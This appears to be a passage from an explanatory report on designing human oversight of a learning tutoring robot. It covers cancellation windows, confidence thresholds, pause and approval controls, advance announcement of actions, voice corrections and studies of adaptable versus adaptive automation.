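How much testing this takes depends on the harm an error could do. In the base case, the robot can drop the window if fewer than 9.5% of its confident proposals are wrong, and about 30 such proposals without an error are reasonable evidence of that. For an action as harmful as pouring hot water in the earlier example, the limit is 0.2%, and establishing that would take more than 1,400 confident proposals without an error. The tutoring robot carried out only about 1,200 actions of all kinds in its 25 supervised sessions.

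If the robot executes confident proposals immediately, the supervisor can't refuse them, so the log will contain few of the robot's confident mistakes. The designer could keep a full window and an alert for a random sample of these proposals. If one confident proposal in ten gets a 1.6-second window, the average delay across confident proposals is 0.16 seconds, and the designer can use the refusals to check whether the robot's confidence is still accurate.

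## Letting the supervisor set the pace

Senft's third suggestion is to let the teacher choose the length of the cancellation window. The teacher would start with a long window while the robot has learned little, and shorten it as she comes to trust its proposals. Unlike a rule based on confidence, this would work even if the robot could not detect when it might be wrong. But the teacher would have to know how good the robot is and how closely she is watching it.

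The cost model supports shortening the window by only about a second as the share of wrong proposals falls from 50% to 10%. If proposals come too fast, as they did in the classroom, the teacher needs a different control.

### Four controls

A teacher can be under pressure for different reasons, and each calls for a different control:

| Control | When it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A longer window | She needs more time to judge each proposal | Every action she leaves alone starts later |
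| A higher confidence requirement for showing a proposal | Proposals come too often | The robot helps less, and she sees fewer of its mistakes |
| A pause button | She has to attend to something else | The robot does nothing until she resumes |
| Explicit approval on demand | She can only glance at the tablet, or an error would be serious | She has to confirm the right actions too |

Suppose half of the robot's proposals are wrong. If its confidence scores are moderately informative, a minimum score that hides a fifth of the right proposals also hides about half of the wrong ones. Of every 100 proposals, the teacher would then see 65, and 38% of those would be wrong instead of 50%. But she can't refuse a proposal she never sees, so the robot may take longer to learn what it shouldn't do.

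The pace of proposals can affect performance as well as comfort. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an experiment in which Cummings and colleagues varied how often software replanned the routes and tasks of a group of unmanned vehicles. Rapid replanning could overload the operator and make the whole system perform worse.

The teacher in the classroom study cancelled every proposal in one early session to be safe, and the robot stored good proposals as mistakes. Pressing a pause button once would have protected the child just as well and avoided those false records. The robot should discard any proposals it makes during a pause without recording them as approved or refused.

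With explicit approval on demand, proposals keep appearing while the teacher is busy, and she can confirm one when she glances at the tablet. Each proposal should still disappear when its validity window ends.

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, tested similar options for when a robot asks questions. Twenty-four people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise arrangements of paper shapes, such as a house made of a pink triangle on a square. Simon could ask to see a particular arrangement. In one version it asked after every example. In another it asked only under certain conditions, such as when the last example had taught it nothing. In a third it asked only when the teacher invited questions.

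The three versions did not differ significantly in how well Simon learned. Two thirds of the teachers preferred inviting questions when asked to choose between the last two versions. With 24 people, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The teachers also taught a different arrangement in each version, which may have influenced their preference. Some teachers forgot to invite questions at all. A teacher could just as easily forget to end a pause, so the tablet should vibrate after about a minute to remind her.

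### From the first hour to the fourth

Suppose a teacher spends four hours training a tutoring robot with one child after another. The proposal rates, error rates and response times below are invented. The last two columns come from the cost model, which assumes here that a wrong action is as bad as 20 seconds of delay and that the teacher is always watching.

| Hour | Proposals shown per minute | Proposals that are wrong | Teacher's median response | Best window | Wrong actions carried out in the hour |
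|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 50% | 2.0 s | 4.1 s | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 30% | 1.5 s | 2.7 s | 5 |
| Third | 6 | 15% | 1.2 s | 1.9 s | 7 |
| Fourth | 6 | 5% | 1.2 s | None | 18 |

In the first hour the teacher sets a high confidence requirement and chooses most actions herself. She lowers it as the robot's proposals improve, so the robot chooses more of the actions. In each of the first three hours she has to stop about one wrong proposal a minute, while the number of right ones rises from one a minute to five, so a count of her refusals alone would miss the robot's improvement.

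The best window shortens because the robot improves and the teacher gets faster. Either change alone would shorten it only to 2.7 seconds by the third hour. If a colleague takes over then and responds as slowly as the first teacher did at the start, the window should therefore lengthen again.

More wrong actions reach the children as the day goes on, even though each window is the best one for its hour. Keeping the 1.9-second window in the fourth hour would stop about 16 of the 18 wrong actions but add almost 11 minutes of waiting. That is too much if the errors are misplaced congratulations, since each counts as 20 seconds of waiting and 16 of them add up to just over five minutes. The extra wait may be well worth it if the errors could upset a child.

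The teacher uses the other two controls for shorter periods. She pauses the robot between children and switches to explicit approval when a child asks her a question. If she introduces new animals in the fourth hour, the robot may make more mistakes, and she will need a cancellation window again.

### Announcing several steps ahead

A robot can give its supervisor more time without slowing down if it announces actions in advance, so that she can judge the coming actions while it carries out the current one. Suppose each action takes *d* seconds and the tablet always shows the next *k* actions. Whenever the robot starts an action, another joins the end of the list, so the supervisor sees each new action *kd* seconds before it begins. With three-second actions, showing one action ahead gives her three seconds, and showing three gives her nine.

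The drawback is that later steps may be out of date when their turn comes. If the plan has a 90% chance of still being valid after each action, a step announced one action ahead still fits 90% of the time, but a step announced three actions ahead fits only 73%. The robot therefore has to recheck each step before starting it. If it substitutes a different action, the supervisor needs a new cancellation window because they haven't seen that action.

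The robot should announce only as far ahead as the supervisor needs. If she needs two seconds to stop an action, one step is enough when each action takes three seconds, but she would have to see four steps when each takes half a second. The robot should also be careful about learning from her silence, because she had to imagine the situation in which the later steps would happen. If the actual situation is different, the robot should not treat her silence as approval of those steps.

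The results in Patel and Chernova's *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) give some idea of how much harder it is for a robot to act further ahead. Their simulated household robot moved objects to where it expected the user to want them. When the simulated user adapted to the robot, 62% of the robot's actions towards the user's current goal were useful, compared with 53% of those towards goals the user had not yet started. When the user followed a script, the figures were 80% and 64%. The robot did not announce its actions. It also predicted current and future goals by different methods, so acting further ahead may explain only part of the difference.

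A robot's actions also change the events it is trying to predict. Two earlier methods had F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.68 when Patel and Chernova tested them on recordings of a user's behaviour. Neither scored above 0.30 when the robot's actions could affect what happened next. Designers should therefore test an announced plan in live sessions, because a recording can't show how a child would react to the robot's first step.

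In the remote-control system that Senft and colleagues built in 2021, the operator decides how far ahead to plan. If the robot can't read a drawer's label, for example, she can first move its camera to find the right drawer, then send a plan to open it, empty it and close it. The 18 participants significantly preferred this system to more direct forms of control. They wrote the plans themselves, which takes more effort than vetoing a robot's plan, but they already knew what each step was for.

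In a review of automation for pilots, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory (USAARL) also advises designers to show what the automation will do next as well as what it is doing now. The PHIL experiments with a headset preview support this advice, at least for a robot that learns from rejected plans.

### Correcting the robot by voice

A supervisor with busy hands could stop an action and replace it in one spoken sentence. Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022), in *Do this instead*, built a system that lets people correct their own instructions before, during or after the robot's action. It looks for expressions such as "actually", "sorry" and "I mean", and checks that the new sentence resembles the last instruction. If the robot is already acting, it then goes through four steps:

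1. It stops the action.
2. It works out which part of the old instruction the speaker wants to replace.
3. It compares the current situation with the new goal and undoes whatever conflicts with it.
4. It carries out the corrected instruction.

In one demonstration, a robot arm had put a soda on a plate when the operator asked for a different meal. The arm removed the soda before packing the new meal.

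Thierauf and colleagues also asked 30 people online to read instructions with corrections and click on what they thought the speaker meant. Their choices matched the system's in 997 of 1,080 cases, or 92%. Agreement was lowest for relative movements, at 79%. Someone who reads "move down" and then "move up instead" may be unsure whether to return to the starting point first.

This survey tested the meaning of corrections and gives no guidance on timing. The system needs most of a sentence to distinguish a correction from "wait for me to give you the block". A robot with a two-second cancellation window can't wait that long. It should stop the timer as soon as it hears "wait" or "no", then work out whether the supervisor is correcting it. A false alarm would then cause only a short delay.

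Undoing an action also has limits. Thierauf and colleagues point out that a robot can't easily repair something broken or take back something it has communicated. A tutoring robot mostly talks, so its supervisor would still need to correct it before it speaks. In a classroom, the child might also overhear a spoken correction, so the tablet is the better choice there.

### Do people choose well?

Researchers call automation adaptable if the person changes its settings, and adaptive if the system changes them itself, for example when the person's workload rises. A cancellation window is adaptable if the supervisor sets its length, and adaptive if the length changes with the robot's confidence.

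Cruise control is a close comparison because the gap to the car ahead limits how long the driver has to react. The US Federal Highway Administration ran simulator experiments in which people followed other cars at a set time gap and had to step in during an emergency. The gap they preferred had no significant effect on whether they avoided a collision. People at shorter distances tended to step in faster, as did drivers in the takeover studies when they had less time.

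*Preferred Following Distance and Performance in an Emergency Event*, from the same line of research, concludes that people's abilities may not match the gap they prefer. So there is no sign that those who chose short gaps were the ones who could handle them. FHWA takes its results as support for having the designer choose one gap or a few.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested whether people benefit from choosing how much a computer explains its advice. Students picked one of two unmanned vehicles for each mission, with advice that was right 80% of the time. In some blocks of missions they could choose between a brief and a full explanation, and in others the researchers decided for them.

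In the first experiment, 73 students chose the full explanation on 39% of missions. In the second, 88 students chose it on 43%. Many people hardly used the choice as intended. In the second experiment, 21 never asked for the full explanation and 12 always did.

In the first experiment, students who varied their choice asked for more help on missions they had rated harder (5.5 out of 10 for difficulty) and chose the brief version on easier ones (3.9). But students asked for more help about as often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% of missions) as when it would cost them less (37%).

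Having the choice did not make the students more accurate than a fixed setting did, and in the first experiment they reported a higher workload with it. This is weaker evidence against choice than it seems, because the students had little to gain by choosing well. The full explanation did not clearly improve their judgement even when everyone received it. The result on risk is more worrying for a cancellation window, because it suggests that a supervisor might take more time over proposals that are hard to judge but not over those that could do serious harm. The students risked only part of a bonus, though, so a supervisor facing real danger may be more careful.

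New users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, let it act without approval throughout about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people switching from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

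Senft expected a similar change as a teacher comes to trust her robot. But these figures don't show whether users relaxed their control at the right time. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it.

Adaptive automation has somewhat better results. *Teaming with Technology*, a review, finds that it reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. Trust is healthier when people can see each change and quickly override it, but changes that are badly timed or hard to understand can erode it. By contrast, *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites research in which adaptable automation brought only limited performance gains. It also warns that people tend to be overconfident about their performance and misjudge their workload. These conclusions come from different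 sets of studies, so they aren't a direct comparison.

### A choice within limits

A designer can combine the two approaches. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) describes systems in which the person normally chooses the level of autonomy, but the system makes that choice in special circumstances, such as under hard time limits. For a supervised robot, the designer could set limits on the cancellation window and let the supervisor choose its length within them.

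Under the cost model, limits seem to matter most when the teacher trusts the robot too much or too little. Suppose a wrong action is as bad as 20 seconds of delay. If one proposal in five is wrong, a teacher who trusts the robot too much and turns off a two-second window doubles the loss per proposal from 2.0 to 4.0 seconds. If only one in twenty is wrong, a teacher who trusts it too little and keeps the window doubles the loss from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds.

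If a wrong action is as bad as 100 seconds of delay, trusting the robot too much is far worse than trusting it too little. Turning the window off when one proposal in five is wrong raises the loss from 2.6 to 20. When only one in twenty is wrong, keeping the 2.8-second window that suits the higher error rate raises the loss from 2.4 to about 2.7. The designer should therefore set a minimum window or require explicit approval for harmful actions, and let the teacher choose the window for harmless ones.

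For praise and encouragement, the tablet could offer cancellation windows of four, three or two seconds, or no window at all. It doesn't need a one-second setting, because the best window is never that short with the response times in the worked example. Choosing between a few fixed settings also takes less effort than using a slider.

The teacher should be able to lengthen the window at any moment, but a shorter one could take effect only with the next child. This would give her time to think about the riskier change. Because people judge their own performance poorly, the tablet could show her how many of the last 20 test proposals she stopped before she shortens the window. When the task changes, the software could automatically restore the longer window and notify her.

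The robot can also make some adjustments without asking. Patel and Chernova's robot learned how early to act by tracking which of its actions the user kept or reversed. After the user rejected an action, the robot did not repeat it for a while. A tutoring robot could hold back its congratulations for a minute after two refusals in a row, so the teacher wouldn't have to change a setting while the child is playing.
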